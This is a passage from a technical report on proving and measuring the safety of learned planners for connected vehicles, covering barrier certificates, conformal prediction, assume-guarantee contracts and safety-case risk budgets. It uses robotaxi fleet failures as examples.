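None of the tasks has two learned controllers acting at once, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. At the Neuweiler roundabout, 16 copies of a 32-input network would act on 80 state variables, so a direct proof is far from feasible. Formal methods are also still fairly uncommon for robots with learned components. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found 181 relevant studies from 2007 to 2024, of which 31 applied formal methods to a learned component.

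### Barrier functions learned by a second network

A proof over five seconds can't show that a car stays safe indefinitely. For that, the developer needs a forward invariant set, and one way to find it is to train a second network $B$ as a barrier function. $B$ takes a state and returns a number, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. $B(x)<0$ for every unsafe state.
2. $B(x)\ge0$ for every state in which the vehicle may start.
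3. From every state with $B(x)\ge0$, the planner's action leads to another state with $B\ge0$.

By induction, a vehicle that starts in a permitted state then never reaches an unsafe one. A learned Lyapunov function similarly certifies that the vehicle will reach its target. The function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and must decrease along every path.

Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ is a distance $d$ from a stationary vehicle ahead, and its planner brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as $B$ gets close to zero. Training has produced $B=d-1.2v$. If all the training examples had speeds below 7 m/s, the third condition held in all of them. But at 10 m/s and 12 metres, $B$ is exactly zero, and after a tenth of a second of full braking the car is travelling at 9.4 m/s and is 11.0 metres away. $B$ is then −0.25, which violates the condition.

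The car could still stop in this state, since it needs only 8.3 metres, so the error is in the certificate. At 20 m/s the same certificate is dangerous, because it accepts a distance of 24 metres when the car needs 33 to stop.

A verifier looks for such states over the whole range, not just among the training examples. When it finds one, the developer adds it to the training data, trains $B$ again and repeats the search. Here, training should bend the straight line towards the correct curve, $d-v^2/12$. The loop ends if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, but it may never end, because a correction in one place can break a condition in another.

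Verified certificates are still small. One set of benchmarks in the 2026 competition has barrier networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for systems with two to six state variables, whereas two cars together have ten. Another set, on a Lyapunov function for a flying robot, replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof then applies to the approximation, so the developer has to bound its difference from the real vehicle separately.

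Many papers publish learned certificates without verifying them. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested a learned barrier that had been trained to meet the barrier conditions only on sampled states. Only 46.4 percent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* that learned certificates guarantee safety in theory but not in practice. Other papers offer only a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, as *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does for a drone in wind.

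GCBF+, a 2024 method from Chuchu Fan's group at MIT, extends learned barriers to many vehicles. It represents each vehicle as a point in a graph and links it to those within sensing range. One network computes a barrier value for each vehicle from its links, and a second chooses the vehicle's action. A theorem shows that if the barrier meets its conditions everywhere, the same pair of networks keeps any number of vehicles apart. This would avoid the growth in the number of joint states that makes direct verification impractical.

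Nobody has verified that GCBF+'s trained barrier meets the conditions of its theorem. Training penalises violations only in sampled states, and the evidence that the trained barrier works comes from simulations with up to 1,024 vehicles and flights with small drones. In a safety case, GCBF+ therefore counts as a well-tested policy, and its theorem can't be used until someone proves that the trained network meets the conditions.

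### Verifying a small controller in place of the planner

SaGe-MP, a method by Nath and colleagues, verifies only a small neural network controller together with the vehicle model, and leaves the large planner unverified. The planners they use produce a whole path at once and often have millions of parameters. One of them is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that generates the path from an image and a written instruction. The controller, which has at most 100 units, steers the vehicle along that path.

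Before deployment, the program does the following:

1. It asks the large planner for a path and discards the path if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. It computes every state the vehicle could reach while the small controller follows that path, from any start in a given box and under any disturbance up to a given size.
3. If these states avoid all obstacles and end in the goal area, it stores the path in a library.

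During operation, the large planner proposes a new path, but the vehicle always follows the most similar path in the library instead of the proposed one.

The controllers in most of the tests had two hidden layers of eight units. Verifying 100 steps took about 100 seconds for a simple wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a drone with 12 state variables. Larger controllers followed paths more accurately but were harder to bound. With three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed set of reachable states grew without limit, although the simulated vehicle stayed on course. Nath and colleagues write that verification tools reach only a few hundred neurons, which is fair for closed loops, but the tools can handle far larger networks when they verify the network alone.

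Verification can reveal dangers that testing misses. In one scenario with a drone and an obstacle, a million simulations produced seven collisions, so a test of 100,000 runs would have had a 50 percent chance of finding none. The computed set overlapped the obstacle, which revealed the danger immediately. But an overlap doesn't prove that a collision can happen, because the set also contains states that the drone never reaches.

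With one of the planners, a diffusion model, 78.5 percent of 126 paths were safe when the drone simply carried them out, and 94.4 percent were safe when the small controller followed them. All the paths in the library are safe under the model's assumptions, partly because the program discards any path it can't verify. The method helps little when no stored path suits the situation.

The guarantee covers a fixed path, a box of starting states, limited disturbances and a period of 5 or 10 seconds. It doesn't cover the large planner, a start outside the box or what happens after the last step. It also doesn't cover other vehicles that react, since the obstacles in the experiments stand still. The program can check stored paths against a new set of obstacles in about 0.12 seconds, but for moving traffic it would need each vehicle's future positions throughout the period. A wheeled robot stayed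 within its computed sets in two physical tests. These support the vehicle model but are too few to establish how often it fails.

In multi-vehicle driving, the approach probably suits backup manoeuvres best. A developer could use it to verify that a car follows the braking path its neighbours expect, despite slopes, wind and steering delays.

### Proving vehicles safe one at a time

Another way to limit the size of the problem is to verify each vehicle separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the developer writes a contract that states what each vehicle may assume about its neighbours and what it guarantees. The proof for one vehicle uses only its own network and these assumptions. The developer then checks that each assumption follows from the neighbours' guarantees.

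For a line of cars in one lane, the contract could require that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² and that no car hits the one ahead. The proof that a car won't hit the one ahead assumes that the car ahead obeys the braking limit, and uses the RSS formula to calculate the safe following distance. The remaining step is to prove, for individual decisions, that whenever the gap is no larger than the RSS distance, the network brakes at 4 m/s² or harder until the car has stopped. If all the cars run the same network, the same proof applies to each of them.

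The RSS distance depends on two speeds, so the developer would split the speeds into small ranges and use the worst case in each. Steps of 1 m/s up to 15 m/s give 225 pairs. If both speeds lie between 14 and 15 m/s, the values from the earlier example give a distance of 29.7 metres, compared with 27.8 when both cars travel at exactly 15 m/s. The extra 1.9 metres is a small loss of road space. It is harder to verify that the network brakes whatever its other inputs are. In *SigmaRL*, these include lane boundaries and a second vehicle, and the wide ranges of these inputs loosen the bounds.

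The method fails if the assumptions are circular. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. One developer proves that car A always stays in its lane if car B does, and another proves the reverse. Together, the proofs do not show that either car will stay in its lane. Both cars could swerve at the same moment without contradicting either proof, because each proof's assumption would then be false.

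The proofs can avoid this circularity by relying only on the other car's past behavior. Suppose each developer proves that their car stays in its lane at the next step if the other car has stayed in its own lane at every step so far. If both cars start in their lanes, they are still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on.

This repair fails when a proof depends on what the neighbour does during the same step, for instance when two cars approach each other and each relies on the other to stand still. Xu and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by dividing the spare distance in advance.

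Arguments about progress need a different remedy. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Suppose a contract says that each of two cars at a junction will go at some point after the other has gone. Both can then wait forever without breaking the contract. Induction over time can't rule this out, because there is no first step at which anything goes wrong. The contract needs an order, such as a rule that the car from the right goes first. If four cars arrive from four directions, that rule is circular too, and the contract must specify one car that goes without waiting.

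Contracts can also fail when a car's neighbours change. The argument for the line of cars assumes that every gap is large enough at the start. A car that cuts in 10 metres ahead breaks this assumption, even if it never brakes harder than 8 m/s² afterwards. The contract must therefore specify when a car may become another's neighbour, and the developer must prove that the network changes lanes only when that condition holds.

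## Guarantees when human behaviour is known only from data

Human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians do not commit in advance to limits on how they will move, and a car that assumed the worst of all of them could hardly move. Developers can instead record how people behave and derive a limit that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Conformal prediction, one of the main tools, works with any prediction network and needs no theory of how people decide. But its guarantee is an average over many encounters, and it can fail badly when the planner's own driving changes what others do. A guarantee of 95 or 99 percent also allows far more failures than is acceptable for road safety, unless almost all cases where people exceed the limit are harmless.

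### A keep-out zone from 99 recordings

Suppose a network predicts where the centre of another car will be in one second. The developer wants to draw a circle around the predicted point that contains the true position 95 percent of the time. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use split conformal prediction to find the radius:

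1. Train the network on one set of recordings, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take 99 new encounters, make one prediction in each, and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Pick the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of errors, $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

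If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the planner treats the other car as 1.2 metres larger on every side. With a required clearance of 0.5 metres, it has to keep its own vehicle at least 1.7 metres from the other car's predicted outline.

The next encounter will add a hundredth error to the 99 recorded ones. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This probability does not depend on the quality of the network, which affects only the size of the circle.

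The number of recordings limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 99 recorded errors, the formula sets the radius for 99 percent coverage to the largest error. Any higher coverage would require a hundredth error, which doesn't exist, so the radius becomes infinite.

### What the average hides

The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future encounters. A developer who happens to record 99 easy encounters gets a circle that is too small. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives a formula for how much the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 recordings, the true coverage is below about 91 percent in one calibration out of 20. Using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th makes the developer 96 percent confident that the resulting circle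 covers at least 95 percent of encounters.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, not for a particular junction or driver. If coverage is 99 percent in nine-tenths of encounters and 59 percent at one junction that accounts for the rest, the average is still 95 percent. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for each situation from finite data without further assumptions.

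Their own experiment shows how an average can hide poor performance on dangerous cases. The monitor uses a general-purpose model for images and text to predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds, and conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. With one threshold for safe and unsafe paths together and a target of 90 percent, the monitor detected only 71 percent of unsafe paths in the CARLA simulator. A separate threshold for unsafe paths raised this to 89.6 percent, but also triggered alarms for 51.8 percent of safe paths. About three-quarters of the alarms were false, even though one path in six in the test was unsafe. In normal traffic, where unsafe paths are much rarer, nearly all alarms would be false.

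### Ten neighbours and thirty steps

A planner needs many predictions to be right at once. With 10 neighbours and 30 future time steps, there are 300 circles. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances. If each circle misses 5 percent of the time, that sum is 15, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. If the misses were independent, all 300 circles would hold in only about one case in five million.

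For 95 percent coverage of all 300 circles together, each circle may miss with probability at most 0.05/300, or one in 6,000. This requires at least 5,999 recorded encounters. With exactly 5,999, each circle's radius is the largest error recorded for that neighbour and time step.

Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. They wanted 95 percent coverage over 30 steps and had 1,500 calibration recordings, so the formula gave the second-largest error at each step. The car drove for 60 steps, but they did not have enough data to calibrate for that many.

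A better approach is to score each encounter by its largest error over all neighbours and time steps. The 95th smallest of 99 such scores then covers all 300 predictions with 95 percent probability, however closely the errors are related. However, one bad prediction three seconds ahead also enlarges the circles for the next tenth of a second, unless the developer first divides each error by the typical error at that step. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use one score per mission for teams of robots because robots that react to each other make related errors.

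The car at the intersection violated the required distance in one of 100 test runs, well within the permitted 5 percent. However, the software differed from the theorem because it used the smallest of several calibrated radii and could relax the distance requirement when no path satisfied it. The result is good evidence about this controller in this simulation, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the car's motion doesn't affect the pedestrians.

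### Certifying the clearance of a chosen path

Accurate position predictions matter only for keeping a distance, so a developer can calibrate the distance directly. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) did this with 300 recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For each drive, a planner chose one of the 15 paths that the rule-based planner PDM generates. The score was the amount by which the planner overestimated its smallest clearance over the next four seconds. Half of the drives were used for calibration and half for testing.

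With a single prediction of the traffic and a target of 90 percent, the planner had to subtract 1.43 metres from its clearance estimate, and could then certify a clearance of at least zero for 69 percent of the test paths. Better predictions make the certificate more useful. When the planner instead averaged the clearance over the worst tenth of many predicted futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share of certified paths rose to 87 percent. Calibration makes the certificate valid, and the calibrated limits held in 93 to 97 percent of test drives.

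Under the guarantee, at most 10 percent of drives have a path that is certified and then comes too close. Because this limit counts all drives, including uncertified ones, half of the planner's certificates could be wrong if it certified only 20 percent of drives. In the test, false certificates occurred in at most 2 percent of drives.

The correction for a single prediction also ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, so a developer can't reuse one city's correction in another. The recorded drivers were reacting to a human driving the car, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for when other drivers react to the planner instead.

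### When the planner changes the traffic

Suppose a developer records pedestrians around a car that always slows down early. The pedestrians walk on steadily, so the prediction errors are small, and the keep-out zone is small too. The planner uses the smaller zone to drive closer and faster. Some pedestrians now stop or run, so the old recordings no longer describe their behaviour.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) measured this effect with simulated vehicles that react to each other. It compared calibrating once with repeated rounds of driving and recalibrating, using the same total amount of calibration data in both cases. In the table, a miss is a prediction whose zone did not contain the other vehicle. A trip counts as completed if the vehicle arrives within 30 seconds without a collision.

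| Vehicles and method | Misses (%) | Collisions (%) | Trips completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no zones | – | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| Two, one calibration | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| Two, repeated calibration | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 |
| Two, repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 |
| Three, no zones | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Three, one calibration | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Three, repeated calibration | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
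| Three, repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

The target miss rate was at most 15 percent with two vehicles and 10 percent with three. A single calibration made the zones far too large with two vehicles, which led to deadlocks, and far too small with three. A developer therefore can't assume that errors caused by the planner's influence on traffic will be in the safe direction.

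Repeated calibration gives a guarantee only once the zones have stopped changing. Binny and Dixit prove that they stop if each change in the zones causes a smaller change in the next round. With three vehicles and no retraining, the zones seemed to settle after four rounds but began to change again when the simulation continued.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round. They start with a zone large enough to be safe under any reaction, drive, and recalibrate. Before using a smaller zone, they add an allowance for how much the change could affect others. Let $r_j$ be the radius in round $j$, $q_j$ the radius that the data from that round would support, and $\kappa$ the largest shift in other people's paths, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius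 must satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|.$$

If the radius is shrinking, the smallest solution is $(q_j+\kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$. In a test with simulated drones, the first radius $r_j$ was 8 metres, the data supported a radius $q_j$ of 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore 3.8 metres, and after five rounds the radius had fallen to about 1 metre.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, this method kept coverage at the 90 percent target and settled at a radius of 0.78 metres. Calibrating only once gave a radius of 0.54 metres, and almost no pedestrian paths stayed inside the zone. Recalibrating without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but coverage later recovered. In the drone test, no method led to collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

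The weak point is $\kappa$, because the proof requires that a small change in the car's motion cause only a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's. People deciding whether to go or yield don't behave this way. If a car slows slightly, a driver at a junction may pull out instead of waiting, and two seconds later be many metres from where they would otherwise have been. Developers can estimate $\kappa$ from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance to control barrier function controllers, and Cherenson and Panagou use one for robot teams, where engineers at least know how the other robots respond.

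Another option is to give more weight to old recordings of situations that the new policy will make more common. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this, starting from a policy already known to be safe. It also notes that the weights are hard to calculate when situations have many variables, as they do in traffic.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes how strongly people react to a predictor with a number $L$, which limits how much the probability of any event can change for a given change in the predictor. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful coverage in every environment of that kind, however much data it uses. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows as $1/(1-L)^2$, so it is 4 times as large at $L=0.5$ as at $L=0$, and 100 times as large at $L=0.9$. This is a worst-case result, and a particular junction may be easier.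 But a developer who has not measured how strongly people react can't know how much data is enough.

### Scenario optimisation and other sampling methods

Scenario optimisation starts from a design problem, such as finding the smallest zone that contains all recorded positions. The developer may discard some of the recordings to make the zone smaller. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give conditions under which the average probability that a new case falls outside is at most

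$$\frac{r+d}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings, $r$ the number discarded and $d$ the number of quantities the developer adjusts. For a circle with a fixed centre, $d$ is 1. Discarding the four largest of 99 errors gives 5/100, or 5 percent, and the radius is the 95th smallest error. This is exactly the circle from conformal prediction, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that the match is no coincidence.

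Scenario optimisation can also choose the zone's shape. An ellipse with adjustable position, size and angle has five parameters, so it must contain all 99 recorded positions to give the same 5 percent bound. It may still cover less road than the circle, because cars usually deviate more along their lane than across it.

A third method is to fix the zone first and then count the misses in fresh recordings. If there are no misses in 99 recordings, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the miss rate at 95 percent confidence. Dietrich and colleagues warn against mixing this method with conformal prediction by choosing the target after seeing the number of misses, a mistake they found in earlier work. All three methods require independent samples from the traffic in which the planner will operate, so switching between them doesn't solve the feedback problem.

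In *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh instead let each robot learn about the others as it moves. The robot estimates the rewards they pursue, with confidence limits, and uses these to calculate the probability of each action they could take. This avoids relying on a fixed set of old recordings, but it assumes that the others choose actions by one of two standard formulas or a mixture of them, which human drivers may not do.

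### How far 95 percent is from road safety

Suppose a car averages 30 km/h and has one encounter per minute. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 400,000 km, which at this pace is one per 800,000 encounters. Over that many encounters, a zone with 95 percent coverage may miss 40,000 times, and one with 99 percent coverage 8,000 times. The car would match human drivers only if at most one of those misses ended in a reported crash.

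It isn't practical to raise the coverage until misses are as rare as fatal crashes should be. The European Union's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour corresponds to one death per 10 million hours of driving, or 600 million encounters. Conformal prediction would need at least that many recorded encounters, and the zone would have to be as large as the worst error in all of them.

Most misses are harmless, because the planner corrects its predictions many times a second, the zone includes some clearance, and other people also brake. With three vehicles and one calibration, Binny and Dixit found misses in 40 percent of predictions but collisions in only about 2 percent of runs. That collision rate is still very high by road standards. The 200 two-vehicle runs had no collisions, but even that result is compatible with a collision rate of 1.5 percent. A developer who relies on a 99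 percent zone therefore has to measure separately how often a miss leads to a collision, using the final version of the planner among people who react to it.

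## Combining proofs, tests and monitoring into one safety case

In a safety case for a learned planner, a proof can rule out collisions while its assumptions hold. Measurements and tests have to show how rarely those assumptions fail, and how rarely a failure injures someone. Combining the two can support a claim of a very low collision rate with far less driving than tests alone would need. The combined calculation is no longer valid when one cause affects many cars at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. Several developers have published outlines of their safety cases, but little of the evidence.

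### A case for the roundabout fleet

For the 16 connected cars at the Neuweiler roundabout, the top claim could read:

> The fleet causes at most one injury collision per ten million vehicle-hours on this roundabout in daylight and dry weather, at speeds up to 50 km/h, while barriers keep all other traffic out. The evidence supports this with 95 percent confidence.

The earlier version of this claim applied only while every radio message arrived on time. This version also applies when messages are late or lost, because collisions during a radio fault injure people too.

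The barriers are a severe restriction, but they are necessary because the proof covers only connected cars that run the filter. If a cyclist or human driver appeared once in every ten vehicle-hours, the chance of an injury collision would have to be at most one in a million per encounter. Supporting that figure would take 3 million encounters without an injury collision. An open roundabout therefore needs a separate safety argument for mixed traffic.

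Five sub-claims support the top claim:

1. No collision happens while the proof's assumptions hold. The evidence is the filter theorem, plus tests that the software implements it.
2. Each assumption rarely fails. The evidence is measurements from the cars, the radio and the site.
3. A failed assumption rarely leads to an injury. The evidence is tests in which engineers cause the failure on purpose.
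4. Cars that stop after a failure don't create a new danger. The evidence is recovery times and drills with the emergency services.
5. All of this remains true as the software, the fleet and the traffic change. The evidence is release tests and monitoring.

Even the first sub-claim needs more than the theorem. The program by Xu and colleagues, for example, accepts a control that breaks a condition by up to 0.4 millimetres. They calculate that this could reduce the clearance between two cars by at most 8 millimetres, which the required clearance of 10 centimetres can absorb. An assessor should look for every such difference between the theorem and the code. The developer also has to account for the time between the filter's checks, either by requiring larger clearances or by extending the proof.

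The next table lists the other assumptions. Its measurements and responses are suggestions, since Xu and colleagues did not simulate these failures.

| Assumption | How it can fail | How the operator measures it | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars can brake at 6 m/s² | Wet leaves, worn brakes | Brake test before each shift, wheel-slip sensors | Slows down and broadcasts a lower limit |
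| Broadcast positions are exact | Reflected satellite signals, sensor drift | Comparison with roadside cameras | Enlarges its clearances and leaves slowly |
| Every message arrives on time | Interference, faulty transmitter | Message counters and time stamps | Brakes along its route |
| Every road user runs the filter | Someone gets past a barrier | Cameras and onboard sensors | Brakes and warns the other cars |
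| A car that joins leaves everyone able to stop | It enters too close to another car | Log of predicted clearances at each entry | Waits until its neighbours confirm contact |
| The filter finishes within 0.1 seconds | Computer overload or crash | Separate timer | A second controller brakes |

Some of these responses come too late. If a car at 50 km/h detects that it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop instead of 16, and the filter may already have let it get too close. The developer should therefore run the filter with a braking limit that the cars almost always exceed.

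The response to a missing message is much stronger, because under the theorem a car may always brake along its own route, even if it doesn't know where the sender is. The guarantee holds as long as the car notices immediately that the message is missing and all other cars keep to their shares. It fails if a message gives a wrong position, or if the first message from a car that nobody knew was there is lost.

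### A risk budget

A risk budget divides the permitted collision rate among the ways in which the proof can fail. Let $f_i$ be how often assumption $i$ fails per vehicle-hour, and $p_i$ the probability that an injury collision follows before the car is safe again. The developer has to show that

$$\sum_i f_i\,p_i \le \lambda^*.$$

All figures in this budget are illustrative. If the target $\lambda^*$ is $10^{-7}$ per hour and a single assumption fails $10^{-4}$ times per hour, each failure must lead to an injury collision with a probability of at most $10^{-3}$. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting this limit requires deliberately causing the failure 3,000 times without an injury collision. The theorem can't replace these tests, because its assumption is false in all of them.

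When there are several assumptions, each gets only part of the budget. The shares below are in injury collisions per billion vehicle-hours and add up to the target of 100.

| Failure | Times per vehicle-hour | Share of budget | Highest chance of an injury collision | Tests needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes | $10^{-4}$ | 30 | 1 in 3,300 | 10,000 |
| Wrong position | $10^{-4}$ | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
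| Missing message | 1 | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Intruder | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Car joins too close | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Filter computer fails | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unknown causes | – | 10 | – | – |

Running 300 million tests of missing messages is infeasible, so the missing-message row relies on the rule that a car brakes when it misses a message. Tests then have to cover only the missing messages that a car fails to notice. If these occur once in a million hours, 300 tests are enough. Most of the other tests would have to run in simulation, with enough track tests to show that the simulator correctly predicts what happens after each failure.

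The failure rates need evidence too. Showing that brakes are too weak less than once in 10,000 vehicle-hours requires 30,000 vehicle-hours without a single instance, which would take 16 cars 78 days of driving day and night. Showing a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour would take the same fleet just over two years. Supporting the whole target by driving alone would take it 214 years without an injury collision.

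The safety case also needs a confidence level for the budget as a whole. The six known failures involve twelve measured limits. If each limit has 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 60 percent. For 95 percent confidence overall, each limit needs about 99.6 percent. The 3 in the $3/n$ rule then becomes 5.5, which increases every test requirement by about 80 percent.

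The reserve for unknown causes of failure is a judgement, and tests of known failures can't confirm it. A developer who leaves out the reserve assumes that all the causes are known.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

The budget treats each car's failures separately. Suppose each car's brakes are too weak once in 10,000 hours. If these failures were independent, at least two of the 16 cars would have weak brakes in the same hour about once in 800,000 hours. But if a tenth of the failures came from causes that affect every car at once, such as ice, all 16 would have weak brakes together once in 100,000 hours. Tests in which only one car has weak brakes don't cover that case.

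On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, so the authority's figure may count some cars more than once.

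The cars could handle dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat these junctions as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, so the power cut that caused the extra requests may also have made them harder to answer.

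A test with one car would not reveal the delays that occur when many cars need remote help at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and take 30 seconds over each. In normal traffic, 1,000 cars that each ask for help once an hour send about 17 requests a minute. If a power cut makes every moving car ask once every ten minutes, the backlog grows until only 400 cars are moving. The other 600 wait about 15 minutes each, although a car tested alone would wait 30 seconds.

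Blocked streets make matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. Freeing cars in the right order is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Failures in a shared policy can take a whole fleet off the road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents in construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with the company's crash record. The ban and the record are compatible because a low average crash rate on city streets is little evidence of safety in freeway construction zones.

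Maps and weather can have the same effect. *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (Aurora, 2025) explains that when one of the company's driverless lorries meets a closed lane, the company can update the map and share the change with all the others. A wrong update would reach them the same way. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in the same month as the freeway ban.

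### When stopping is dangerous

Under the filter theorem, a standstill is safe as long as the cars keep their clearances. In San Francisco, stationary cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo cars needed manual retrieval at least 63 times.

Over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure caused the stops and that minor collisions followed, although police said nobody was injured.

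A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a vehicle reaches after a failure. Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4. Aurora's lorries try to reach preferred stopping places on roads beside the motorway, because a motorway shoulder is itself risky.

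At the roundabout, a general radio failure would make all 16 cars brake. They would avoid each other but might block every exit. The developer could add a second stage, in which the cars leave one at a time at 2 m/s using only their own sensors. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to react needs about 1.3 metres to stop. The cars need an agreed order for leaving that doesn't depend on the radio. This stage also needs its own tests, because the theorem doesn't cover cars without radio contact.

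### What an update does to the evidence

A new planner leaves some of the evidence intact and invalidates the rest.

| Evidence | After retraining the planner | After changing the filter or brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter theorem | Still holds | Holds only if the new version meets its conditions |
| Proof about the network's outputs | Run it again | Still holds |
| Proof about the vehicle's motion under the network | Run it again | Run it again |
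| Keep-out zones based on recordings | Recalibrate | Recalibrate if the car drives differently |
| Tests of failed assumptions | Repeat | Repeat |
| Collision-free distance | Start again | Start again |

Tests of failed assumptions are easy to overlook after retraining because the theorem covers any policy. But their results can change, since the policy determines how close the cars are and how fast they are going when an assumption fails. Further training cut the unfiltered collision rate of Xu and colleagues' policies by a factor of about 20, so an update could change the chance of a collision by that much in either direction if the filter's computer fails.

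A half-finished update can also violate the theorem's requirement that two cars' shares of their spare distance add up to 100 percent. For example, the old software might give the car behind 84 percent, while the new software divides the distance equally. If the car behind still has the old version and the car in front has the new one, their shares may total 134 percent. Changing the braking manoeuvre on only some cars causes a similar problem, because their neighbours then predict the wrong path.

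Updating all the cars at once avoids mixed versions, but a faulty update then affects the whole fleet. It is safer to include a version number in every message and let cars running the old and new versions onto the roundabout only in separate groups.

Evidence can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. It changed the system across its fleet only after the December failure. A safety case should therefore specify the largest fleet, the busiest traffic and the smallest remote staff to which its evidence applies.

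Aurora calls a safety case closed when the evidence supports every claim. For each new route, software capability or vehicle type, it follows a release process meant to keep the case closed. If a test fails, a board of senior managers can accept the risk or have it reduced or removed. An assessor should ask for the list of accepted risks, because a closed case may still contain many.

### Feeding road data back into the case

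Monitoring is most useful when it counts failed assumptions, which are much more common than collisions. The 16 cars drive about 11,700 vehicle-hours a month if they run continuously. At the budgeted rate, the operator should see an average of about 1.2 cases of weak brakes a month. If the true rate were ten times higher, it would see about 12.

The operator could investigate any month with five or more cases. At the budgeted rate, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 12 years, and at ten times that rate, it would detect the problem in the first month with 99 percent probability. By comparison, if injury collisions were ten times as frequent as the target allows, the fleet would still average only one every seven years.

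Aurora tracks similar warning signs, such as the rate of hard braking, which it calls safety performance indicators. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate suggests something has changed and prompts an investigation. At the roundabout, the operator could also track how often the filter intervenes.

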